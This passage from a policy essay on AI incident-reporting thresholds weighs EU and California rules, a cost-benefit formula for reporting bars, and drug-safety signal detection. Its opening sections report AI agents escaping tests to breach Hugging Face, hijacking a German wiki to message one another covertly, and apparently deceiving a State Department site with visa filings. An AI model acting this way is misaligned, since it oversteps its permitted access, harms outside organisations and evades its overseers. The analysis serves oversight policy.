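Even if the Act covers the models, the breach is reportable only if it counts as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it does, because the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and did no clear damage to fundamental rights or property. Exposure of personal data could change that. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

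The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, leads to the opposite result because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's non-binding guidelines classify such breaches as serious incidents. On that reading, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, five days after it linked its models to the attack.

Fischer and Presta say that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response.

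OpenAI has not reported every escape. In May its models also got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew of this but had received no formal report. Euractiv also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

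### A wiki and twenty visa forms

Hugging Face's security team found the intrusion and announced it five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Two other incidents did less visible harm, and neither had a victim as well placed to report it.

Starting in mid-May, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki about coding, and used it to pass messages to one another. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers found the activity. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, and reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident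 the next day. According to Engadget, OpenAI had stayed quiet because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already.

That is a poor reason to withhold a report. A second incident of the same kind shows an authority that the first was not a one-off, and the wiki activity began almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

The wiki incident is harder to fit into the rules than the Hugging Face breach. Nobody has shown measurable harm, and anyone could edit the site, so it is debatable whether the agents breached its security. Mission Local reports that California's law did not cover the incident. OpenAI still filed a report with the Commission, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and The Next Web notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting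 a model that misbehaves without concrete consequences.

The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a State Department website are an even weaker case. No one was injured, and if the model deceived anyone, it was the department, while California's category covers only deception of the developer. The filings also fit none of the EU's four harms, only the voluntary federal definition of a control incident. The department had the forms but may have had no way to tell that an AI had sent them, so in practice disclosure depended on Anthropic.

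In these three cases, people outside the company were less able to report the incidents that did less harm. A trigger that requires harm therefore leaves out the events that an authority most depends on the developer to report.

### OpenAI and California lawmakers respond

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that "could" get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

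The word "could" in that definition is important because it would remove the need for actual harm. The definition is otherwise narrow. It closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the wiki, which held no secrets, or the visa forms, which were on a public site. The extension to unreleased models addresses a problem that exists mainly in the EU. California's report form already asks whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and the July breach fell outside California's rule because of the lack of harm and the wording of the deception category.

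OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of agent hacks 18 days before OpenAI's request. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The legislative session was almost over, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

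State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in late July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Both statements can be true, but Wiener was defending his own bills while running for Congress, and SB 1047 was never applied to a real event. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

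Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. When the reporting threshold is this high, the state can't tell from a lack of reports whether a company had no reportable incident or hid one.

### Whether a lower harm bar would have caught it

Lowering California's casualty threshold from 50 people, even to one, would not have made the July breach reportable, because no one was injured. The breach is often cited against that threshold and the state's $1 billion one. A lower dollar threshold might have covered it, depending on what Hugging Face spent on rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, but companies would then be arguing about repair costs when the concern is that agents had escaped.

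So the case is evidence against requiring harm, but only weak evidence against using one threshold for every domain. A uniform rule that made every unauthorised escape into an outside system reportable would have covered Hugging Face and, on a broad reading, the wiki and the visa forms. But we can't tell from a single breach how many reports such a rule would produce. OpenAI's review after July found a few more cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other public services, and a rule without a harm requirement would bring in similar reports from every developer. Whether an authority could learn from these reports or would be overwhelmed depends on how many there are.

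## How to calculate where the bar should sit

Whether a large volume of reports is worth having depends on the cost of each report and the harm a true one prevents. A rule-maker can roughly estimate both. The bar is the lowest probability at which a warning is worth reporting, and it equals the cost of a report divided by the benefit of a true one.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a company sees signs that its model is dangerous, and let p be the probability that the danger is real. Writing and reading a report costs r in total, whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, the report averts harm worth B. On average the report averts p × B of harm, so it is worth sending when p × B is at least r, which means p must be at least r/B.

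*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same formula to explain why animals often flee when there is no danger. If fleeing burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, an animal should run from any noise that has at least a 1% chance of being a lion. This assumes that running always works, but reports don't always prevent harm, so B counts only the harm a report can be expected to prevent. If an attack would do $20 billion of damage and a report gives the authority a 5% chance of stopping it, B is $1 billion. If the authority never acts on reports, B is zero and no report is worth sending.

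Doctors often have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis, and the treatment itself can do harm. Decades ago, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer reached the same rule by working out how sure a doctor needs to be. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person and B is the net benefit of treating a sick one. In reporting, the harm of a needless report is r, and the net benefit of a true one is the averted harm minus r. Putting those into the formula gives r/B, where B now stands for the averted harm.

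The threshold therefore depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

### Three domains and one bar of 1%

The figures below are invented. A report costs $10,000 to write and read in every domain, and the domains differ only in how much harm a true report averts.

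| Domain | Harm averted (B) | Bar (r/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | $50,000 | 20%, or 1 in 5 |
| Medical triage | $2 million | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| Help with making weapons | $1 billion | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

If a uniform bar of 1% replaced the three bars, a company that sees a 5% chance of a credit-scoring fault would have to report it. The report costs $10,000 and averts $2,500 of harm on average, a net loss of $7,500. Another company that sees a 0.5% chance that its model gives real help with a weapon would stay silent, which saves $10,000 but gives up $5 million of expected averted harm. It would take about 665 of the credit-scoring reports to lose as much as that one missing weapon report.

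A uniform bar of 1% makes sense only if a true report averts $1 million of harm in every domain. Requiring reports only after harm is confirmed is like setting the bar close to 100%, which the formula supports only where the harm a report averts barely exceeds the cost of reporting.

### False alarms and misses

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, sorts decisions made on unclear evidence into four outcomes. For a company, reporting a real danger is a hit, and staying quiet about one is a miss. Reporting a danger that isn't real is a false alarm, and staying quiet in that case is a correct rejection. With evidence of fixed quality, a decision-maker cannot reduce misses without accepting more false alarms (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*), but better evidence can reduce both.

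A low bar produces many false alarms even when it is the right bar. At a bar of 0.001%, all but one in 100,000 of the weakest reports will be wrong. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) calculated the effect for earthquake alerts in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, using the example of a user for whom damage costs 100 times as much as taking cover. If the user acts only when damaging shaking is at least 50% likely, alerts cut losses by 28%. If the user acts at 5%, alerts cut losses by 80%, although 79% of them are false. By the r/B rule, this user should act at 1%.

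Alerts do much less for users whose precautions cost nearly as much as the damage. In one of Minson and colleagues' examples, a printer can spend $200 on stopping the presses to avoid a $1,000 jam, so even perfect alerts could save only 80% of the loss. The invented figures for credit scoring have the same five-to-one ratio, so paperwork would use up a fifth of the benefit even with the best possible trigger.

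The probability in the rule also depends on how rare the danger is, not just on how good the test is. Suppose a safety test flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one model in 100,000 can help someone build a weapon. A flagged model then has only about a 0.09% chance of being dangerous. Every flag is still worth reporting, even though about 999 in 1,000 are false, because 0.09% is 90 times the 0.001% bar. Now suppose a test with the same error rates looks for a credit-scoring fault that affects one system in 1,000. A flagged system has about an 8% chance of having the fault, which is much higher than 0.09% but too low to report because the bar for that fault is 20%.

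### Checking before reporting

The r/B rule assumes that the company must decide on the evidence it has, but often it can investigate first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the medical version of this problem. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, runs a test between the two, and treats at once above the upper one.

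The same approach works for reports. Suppose a company can run a check that costs $1,000, misses 1% of real dangers and never raises a false alarm. With the figures above, the thresholds are as follows.

| Domain | Stay silent below | Report without checking above |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 2.5% | 87% |
| Medical triage | 0.05% | 30% |
| Help with making weapons | 0.0001% | 0.09% |

In credit scoring, a company should check nearly everything before it reports. With weapons help, it should report without checking once the probability reaches 0.09%. At that probability, the check saves about $9,000 because it usually shows that no report is needed. But the check also has a 1% chance of missing a real danger, which adds an expected loss of $9,000 (1% of 0.09% of $1 billion) and cancels the saving. Delay would lower the figures in the last column further, because a danger can do harm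 while the company is checking.

A rule that gives a company time to confirm its suspicions before the reporting period starts is reasonable in low-stakes domains but harmful in high-stakes ones.

### When the authority can read only so many reports

The calculation so far assumes that every worthwhile report gets read, but authorities have limited staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that reading and investigating reports takes ongoing funding and people, and notes that running mandatory cyber-incident reporting is estimated to cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years.

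Suppose an office can read three reports a week and six arrive, all of them worth more than the $10,000 they cost.

| Warning | Probability (p) | Harm averted (B) | p × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | 0.5% | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Medical triage | 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Medical triage | 3% | $2 million | $60,000 |
| Credit scoring | 90% | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Weapons help | 0.002% | $1 billion | $20,000 |
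| Credit scoring | 25% | $50,000 | $12,500 |

The office averts the most harm, $6.26 million on average, by ranking the reports by p × B and reading the top three. If it reads the three most likely warnings instead, it averts about $1.26 million and does not read the first weapons report.

Scarce attention raises every bar, because a new report is worth reading only if it beats the third one. It must be worth more than $60,000 instead of $10,000. The bar for triage rises from 0.5% to 3%, and the bar for weapons help from 0.001% to 0.006%. The bar for credit scoring would be 120%, so a report of one credit-scoring case isn't worth reading even if the fault is certain. Companies could still report small cases in bundles, since one report that averts $50,000 of harm in each of 100 places is worth $5 million.

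The office can rank reports before reading them in full only if the first lines of the form state the domain and how likely the danger is. Companies can't see the queue, so the authority has to publish the higher bars and lower them when it has more staff. It should probably hire that staff, because each week it turns away a report worth $45,000 that would cost $10,000 to handle.

### When the stakes are wrong by a factor of ten

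B is probably the weakest number in the calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one type of attack. The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

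Because the bar is r/B, a tenfold error in B moves the bar tenfold. Suppose the true stakes of a triage fault are $2 million, so the right bar is 0.5%. If a rule-maker guesses $20 million, the bar is set at 0.05% and companies send some reports that aren't worth sending, but each wastes at most the $10,000 it costs. If the rule-maker guesses $200,000, the bar is set at 5%, and a company that stays silent about a warning just under 5% gives up nearly $100,000 of expected benefit to save $10,000.

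Whether that is a reason to guess high depends on how many weak warnings there are. If as many warnings fall between 0.05% and 0.5% as between 0.5% and 5%, the total loss from guessing ten times too low is nearly five times the loss from guessing ten times too high. But weak warnings are probably more common than strong ones. If every tenfold drop in probability brings ten times as many warnings, the loss from guessing too high is nearly five times the loss from guessing too low. So "when in doubt, report" is good advice only where doubtful cases are fairly rare, and an authority can't know whether they are until it has counted some.

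A uniform bar also has errors, because using 1% everywhere amounts to valuing every domain at $1 million. That is 20 times too high for credit scoring, half the right figure for triage and 1,000 times too low for weapons help. If strong and weak warnings are equally common, a weighted bar for weapons help with a tenfold error loses less than a hundredth as much as the 1% bar. For triage, the 1% bar does better than a weighted bar with a tenfold error. If weak warnings are very numerous, a weapons bar set ten times too low can also do slightly worse than the 1% bar, because it lets in so many nearly worthless reports.

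Weighting is useful when the stakes differ between domains by much more than the rule-maker's likely error in estimating them. In the invented figures, the stakes differ by a factor of 20,000, so even very rough estimates would rank weapons help and credit scoring correctly.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

For the most dangerous capabilities, p may be as uncertain as B. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether tests of how much AI helps with chemical and biological weapons underestimate or overestimate the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that has to calculate p for a weapons warning therefore lacks much of the information it needs.

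Cyberattack risk is easier to estimate, because experts can draw on decades of breach reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that estimates for biology have to come mainly from panels of experts. A computer simulation can combine their answers into a range, and a rule can then refer to a point in that range. The choice of point matters a great deal when experts disagree. Suppose the bar is one in 100,000, and nine experts put the chance of real weapons help at one in a million while the tenth expert puts it at one in 1,000. The median is one in a million, a tenth of the bar, but the average is about one in 10,000, ten times the bar. The r/B rule calls for the average, so one well-informed dissenter can trigger a report.

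Very small estimates need extra scrutiny because a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the real figure is about one in a million, which is still below the weapons bar. But if both chances are one in 100, the figure is one in 10,000, and the company should report. A company that doesn't report possible weapons help because the danger is "practically impossible" therefore needs an argument that is very unlikely to be wrong. A second, independent argument helps, since both would have to fail.

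Estimates also depend on who makes them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls that NASA's managers told investigators of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The managers' figure equals the weapons bar, while the engineers' figure is 1,000 times higher.

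Critics object that this reasoning can make any probability, however tiny, look worth acting on if someone describes a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price finds the objection reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. That answer is less convincing for a reporting rule, which has to handle thousands of warnings of very uneven quality. A better safeguard is for the authority to fix B for each domain in advance. Then nobody can lower the bar by imagining a worse disaster, and companies will find it harder to raise the bar by playing down the stakes.

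### Deaths, distress and dignity

The calculation above puts a price on everything, including lives. Regulators in other fields disagree widely about how much risk of mass deaths is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

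Some harms are even harder to put a value on. When Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on real incidents, they found that psychological distress, emotional dependence and violations of dignity did not fit the descriptions on existing severity scales. AI-generated sexual deepfakes reached only level 3 of 5 in several categories. The framework had no way to combine those ratings, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe.

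Harms that share a unit are easy to add. US regulators used to set separate risk limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. According to Koessler and colleagues, they later replaced these with a single limit on the combined risk. All three threaten people's lives and health, so the risks can be summed. A lost job and a humiliating image have no common unit, so they can't be added in the same way.

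A severity scale without dollar values only partly avoids the need to price harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including privacy and civil rights, and described what each level would mean for intangible harms. A rule-maker could attach a bar to each level without stating a dollar value, but the bar would still imply one. If a report costs $10,000, a 1% bar for intimate deepfakes implies that preventing one case is worth $1 million.

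It may be more honest to ask instead how many false reports the public would accept in order to catch one true one. Someone who would accept 99 has chosen a bar of 1%. People can answer that without pricing dignity, and can give different answers for different harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues do something similar for patients. They multiply the treatment threshold by a number for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. Anyone who thinks that no amount of paperwork justifies leaving a rights violation unreported should put such violations on an always-report list, though those reports would still take time to read.

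### When one bar does as well

A single bar is good enough when the stakes are similar everywhere it applies, as they often are under a narrow law, such as one that covers only medical triage software. It also works when an easy check settles almost every case. In the settled cases, the probability of a real danger is close to zero or 100%, so bars of 1% and 20% select the same warnings.

One low bar can do better than several weighted ones if warnings are few. Suppose the authority applies the weapons bar of 0.001% to every domain and receives 400 extra credit-scoring reports a year as a result. They waste at most $4 million. Under weighted bars, a weapons warning at 0.5% would go unreported if someone filed it under credit scoring by mistake, because the bar there is 20%. The expected loss from that one missed warning is more than $4 million. With one bar, a wrong label can't keep a warning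 from being reported. But the authority needs enough staff to read the 400 extra reports. If it can read only three a week and takes them in the order they arrive, the weapons warning could wait more than two years.

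## How drug safety monitoring sets its triggers

For decades, drug regulators have received more reports than they can investigate. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Many reports describe a symptom of the patient's illness or a side effect already on the label. Regulators manage the volume with two triggers. One determines which cases a company must report and how soon, and the other determines which patterns in the pooled reports should be investigated.

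### Sending in single cases

A drug company must report a suspected side effect once it has an identifiable patient, a person who reported the case, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to show that the medicine caused the reaction.

The reporting deadline depends on whether the case is serious. A case is serious if the patient died or nearly died, went to hospital, suffered lasting disability or had a child with a birth defect. Doctors can classify other events as serious on medical grounds. In the US, the deadline also depends on whether the reaction is unexpected, meaning that the drug's label does not mention it.

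| Type of case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, but already on the label | In a periodic report: every three months for three years after approval, then yearly | 15 days |
| Not serious | In the same periodic report | 90 days, for cases in Europe |

The US deadlines come from section 314.80 of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulations. They scale with novelty as well as harm, because the regulator learns less from another case of a reaction that doctors already know about. No AI law in force sets its deadlines by both. OpenAI's reason for not disclosing the German wiki incident was that it resembled incidents already disclosed. Under the US drug rules, that reason would let a company report later, but the company would still have to report.

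### Finding patterns in the pool

A single report rarely shows that a drug did harm, because people who take medicines are often ill already. Regulators therefore look for disproportionality, where an adverse event appears in a larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about others. The simplest measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the first share by the second.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three conditions for a signal, the regulators' word for a possible link that deserves investigation. A signal requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and chance alone would give a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20.

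Here is the rule applied to two invented drugs and reports of fainting.

| | Reports of fainting | Share | Ratio | Chi-squared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 12 of 600 | 2% | 4 | 23 | Signal |
| Drug B | 2 of 100 | 2% | 4 | 2 | No signal |
| All other drugs | 300 of 60,000 | 0.5% | | | |

Both drugs have the same ratio, but the evidence is much stronger for drug A. If drug A were no different from the others, about three of its 600 reports would mention fainting, and chance would produce 12 or more less than once in 10,000 times. On the same assumption, the expected number for drug B is about 0.5, and chance would produce two or more reports about 9% of the time. One more report of fainting would make drug B a signal. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of possible events would contain a huge number of drug-event pairs with evidence as weak as drug B's.

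(The chi-squared values include the usual correction for small counts. Without it, drug B scores 4.5 and fails only because it has two reports.)

Evans and colleagues tested the rule on the UK's database, using the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patient's disease and 17% needed further evaluation. The known side effects suggest that the rule finds real ones, but only the last group, about 80 signals, could have given the regulator new information. The test was also easy, since drugs with few reports would often have failed the three-report minimum.

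Other measures adjust the score itself to allow for small numbers of reports. The information component, which the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre uses, adds one half to both the observed and expected numbers of reports, divides the first by the second, and takes the logarithm. Adding the halves lowers drug A's ratio from about 4 to 3.5 and drug B's from 4 to 2.5. The FDA's measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), also pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1, by an amount estimated from the whole database.

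The information component and EBGM are both Bayesian: they start by assuming that nothing unusual is going on and move away from that assumption as reports arrive. Analysts usually look at the bottom of the likely range instead of the best estimate. *Safety analysis of Oseltamivir and Baloxavir Marboxil after market approval*, a comparison of two flu drugs, gives the usual cut-offs as above 0 for the information component and at least 2 for EBGM.

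### Three reports or five

The choice of measure matters little. In a European project, researchers tested 15 detection rules, built on five measures, in seven databases that companies and regulators maintain, and no measure was consistently better. Drawing on that work, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) concludes that the cut-offs strongly affect performance, while different measures can do about equally well with suitable cut-offs. It advises regulators to limit false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio. A high minimum ratio would hide side effects that raise a risk only modestly, however many people they affect.

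Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, give figures on the effect of requiring a minimum number of reports. They treated 37,154 side effects from the labels of EU-authorised medicines as the correct answers and counted how many the agency's rule would flag.

| Minimum number of reports | Combinations flagged | Known side effects among them | Share that were known |
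|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 46,309 | 4,577 | 9.9% |
| Five | 30,483 | 4,143 | 13.6% |

Lowering the minimum from five to three adds 15,826 flags, of which 434, or about one in 36, are known side effects. By the cost rule, the lower minimum is justified only if finding one more side effect is worth checking about 36 more flags. The true rate is probably somewhat higher than one in 36, because the answer key counts side effects that nobody has discovered yet as false alarms.

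The agency requires at least three reports for medicines under additional monitoring, which are mostly new, and at least five for the rest. The argument for the lower minimum is that regulators know less about new medicines. According to the guideline, flags also become less accurate the longer a product has been on the market. An AI authority could similarly require fewer reports to trigger an investigation in the months after a model's release.

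Even with five reports, the rule flagged only 11.2% of the side effects on the labels. Candore and colleagues found that 81% of the labelled side effects had never appeared in a EudraVigilance report, so the rule could not have flagged them. Many come from clinical trials, which can detect a slight rise in a common symptom that no doctor would think to report. The rule flagged 25.7% of the side effects that came to light only after a medicine was on sale.

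Searching pooled reports also finds problems sooner. The European Medicines Agency tested its method on data from September 2003 to March 2007 and on 532 side effects that regulators had added to the labels of 191 products. *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2010) reports that the method would have flagged the side effect significantly earlier in about 54% of cases. This figure may overstate the benefit because the agency was judging its own system and knew which side effects were real.

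Staff still have to do most of the work after a flag. In 2025 the agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, 27 of them from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a new warning on a label. An AI authority that copied only the statistical method would have a long list of flags and nobody to check them.

### Events that need no statistic

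If drug B's two reports concerned liver failure instead of fainting, the agency would review them immediately. It keeps a list of designated medical events, and staff review any report that mentions one, whatever the ratio or the count. The list had 62 entries when the agency published it, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It includes liver failure, blindness and anaphylactic shock. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page calls the list a "safety net".

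The list makes an exception for serious harms to a statistical test that is otherwise largely the same for all events. A second, longer list of important medical events also accounts for severity, because the agency's routine rule flags only events on that list. Liver failure needs one report to trigger a review, kidney damage needs three or five reports and a raised ratio, and a rash that is on neither list may never trigger one.

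The short list contains severe events that are often caused by medicines, so a single report already makes it fairly likely that a drug is responsible. The agency leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. It does not put every death on the list, and its guideline warns that giving priority to all reports of deaths may produce many false signals. In terms of the cost rule, one report is enough only when both the probability and the stakes are high.

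Events on an always-report list for AI should pass the same test. An AI agent copying a model's weights to an outside server belongs on the list because it is grave and hardly ever has an innocent explanation. The suicide of a chatbot user is at least as grave, but people who use chatbots take their own lives for many reasons, so a list that included every such death would mostly collect cases where the chatbot played no part. A better entry would describe what the system did, such as giving a suicidal user instructions for killing themselves.

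The list also matters because a statistical trigger that requires three cases cannot help with the worst harms. A single theft of model weights should be enough to start an investigation.

### What mandatory reports of minor cases added

Until November 2017, companies had to send EudraVigilance only the serious cases from Europe. Since then they have had to send non-serious cases too, and the non-serious share of European reports has risen from under 25% to 61.6%. This let Candore and colleagues, most of them agency staff, measure what non-serious cases contribute by running the detection rule with and without them.

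Adding the minor cases raised the share of known side effects that the rule caught from 10.8% to 11.2%, and the accuracy of the flags stayed at 13.6%. The number of flags rose by 5.5%. To see how much of that increase came from volume alone, the researchers shuffled the minor reports so that the drugs and reactions no longer matched. Adding the shuffled reports still raised the number of flags by 4.4%.

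The result supports critics of broad reporting duties, but the test put minor reports at a disadvantage because the agency's rule looks only for important medical events, which minor reports rarely mention. When applied to minor reports alone, the rule raised few flags, but 41.4% of those flags were known side effects, according to the tables published with Candore and colleagues' paper.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, reach a similar view about AI without using these data. They recommend that mandatory reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events and that voluntary reporting cover the rest, because broad or vague duties can swamp a system with poor reports. The European figures are a reasonable argument for this approach to minor harms, but they are of little help in deciding how to treat near misses. A mild rash rarely means that the patient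 narrowly avoided liver failure, whereas an agent that escapes its sandbox without doing damage has shown that it can escape.

### Missing reports and publicity

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with what intensive monitoring had found. The median study found that 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. An earlier review, which *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update, found that doctors' knowledge and attitudes are major factors in under-reporting.

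Under-reporting does not change the proportional reporting ratio if doctors report the same share, say 6%, of every kind of event for every drug, because all the counts shrink by the same proportion. But it does make the minimum number of reports harder to reach. At a reporting rate of 6%, three reports represent about 50 real cases, and a single report of liver failure may represent 17. That is another reason to review some events after one report.

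The ratio becomes misleading when the reporting rate changes for one drug and one event, as it can after news coverage. Suppose drug C has three reports of fainting among 600, the same rate as other drugs. A newspaper then runs a story about a driver who fainted after taking it, and nine more people report fainting spells from the past year. Drug C now has 12 reports among 609, a ratio of nearly 4 and a chi-squared value far above the cut-off, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. The first three reports probably represented about 50 cases, so many were still unreported when the story ran.

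The European Medicines Agency lists publicity about unfounded concerns among the reasons that reports about a product can rise without any new danger. It suggests watching how the ratio changes over time, because a story that makes people report everything about a drug raises both the numerator and the denominator. That does not help with drug C, because the story named one event.

AI products get a lot of press, so an AI authority would face this problem often. It could ask for the date of each event as well as the date of the report, and check whether the signal was there before the story ran. It should still keep the later reports, because they may be the first evidence of how many cases had gone unreported.

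### Finding which people are harmed

Comparing products cannot show that one product treats some of its users worse than others. A lender's credit-scoring system may reject too many qualified applicants from one group, but each applicant sees only their own rejection. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports about AI become useful evidence only when someone pools them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for pooling them.

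The test compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of the people who use the system. Suppose women over 50 make up 10% of a lender's applicants and 18% of those who complain about a rejection, a ratio of 1.8. They may just be more likely to complain, so the test needs an assumption about how much more. If they file at most 25% more complaints per wrongful rejection than the average applicant, they are wrongly rejected at least 1.8/1.25 = 1.44 times as often. If they might file 80% more, the ratio doesn't show that they are wrongly rejected more often.

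Complaints arrive one at a time, and someone who tests the data again after each one will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues avoid this with a method that works like betting. It is as if a gambler started with one dollar for each group and, with each new complaint, bet that complaints come from that group more often than the chosen limit allows. If the group is within the limit, the chance that its dollar ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, raising the alarm at $290 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 10%.

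Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the US. Young men are now known to face a higher risk. When set to look for groups that made up at least twice their expected share of reports, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, before studies confirmed the pattern by age and sex. Across three versions of the test and three limits, the alarm came after 34 to 111 reports. Unlike a regulator in early 2021, Dai and colleagues knew to search for myocarditis, although they point out that case studies had already raised the concern by then.

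Dai and colleagues' second example shows how much the limit matters. They took real 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders and simulated which rejected applicants would complain, under three assumptions about who complains most. With a limit of 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 complaints on average. With a limit of 1.8, it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400. The groups it flagged first had in fact been rejected 65% to 98% more often than average despite healthy finances. Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low limit and raising it, which their method allows without making the test statistically invalid.

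An AI authority could therefore detect some kinds of discrimination from a few hundred complaints about one system. But the test shows only that a group is over-represented among the complaints, so an investigator still has to find out whether the complaints are justified.

### What AI reporting lacks

Medical devices that contain AI already fall under a mature reporting system, so they suggest how the drug model would work for AI. In the US, device makers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. The malfunction category makes reporting near misses mandatory, a kind of requirement AI companies have opposed.

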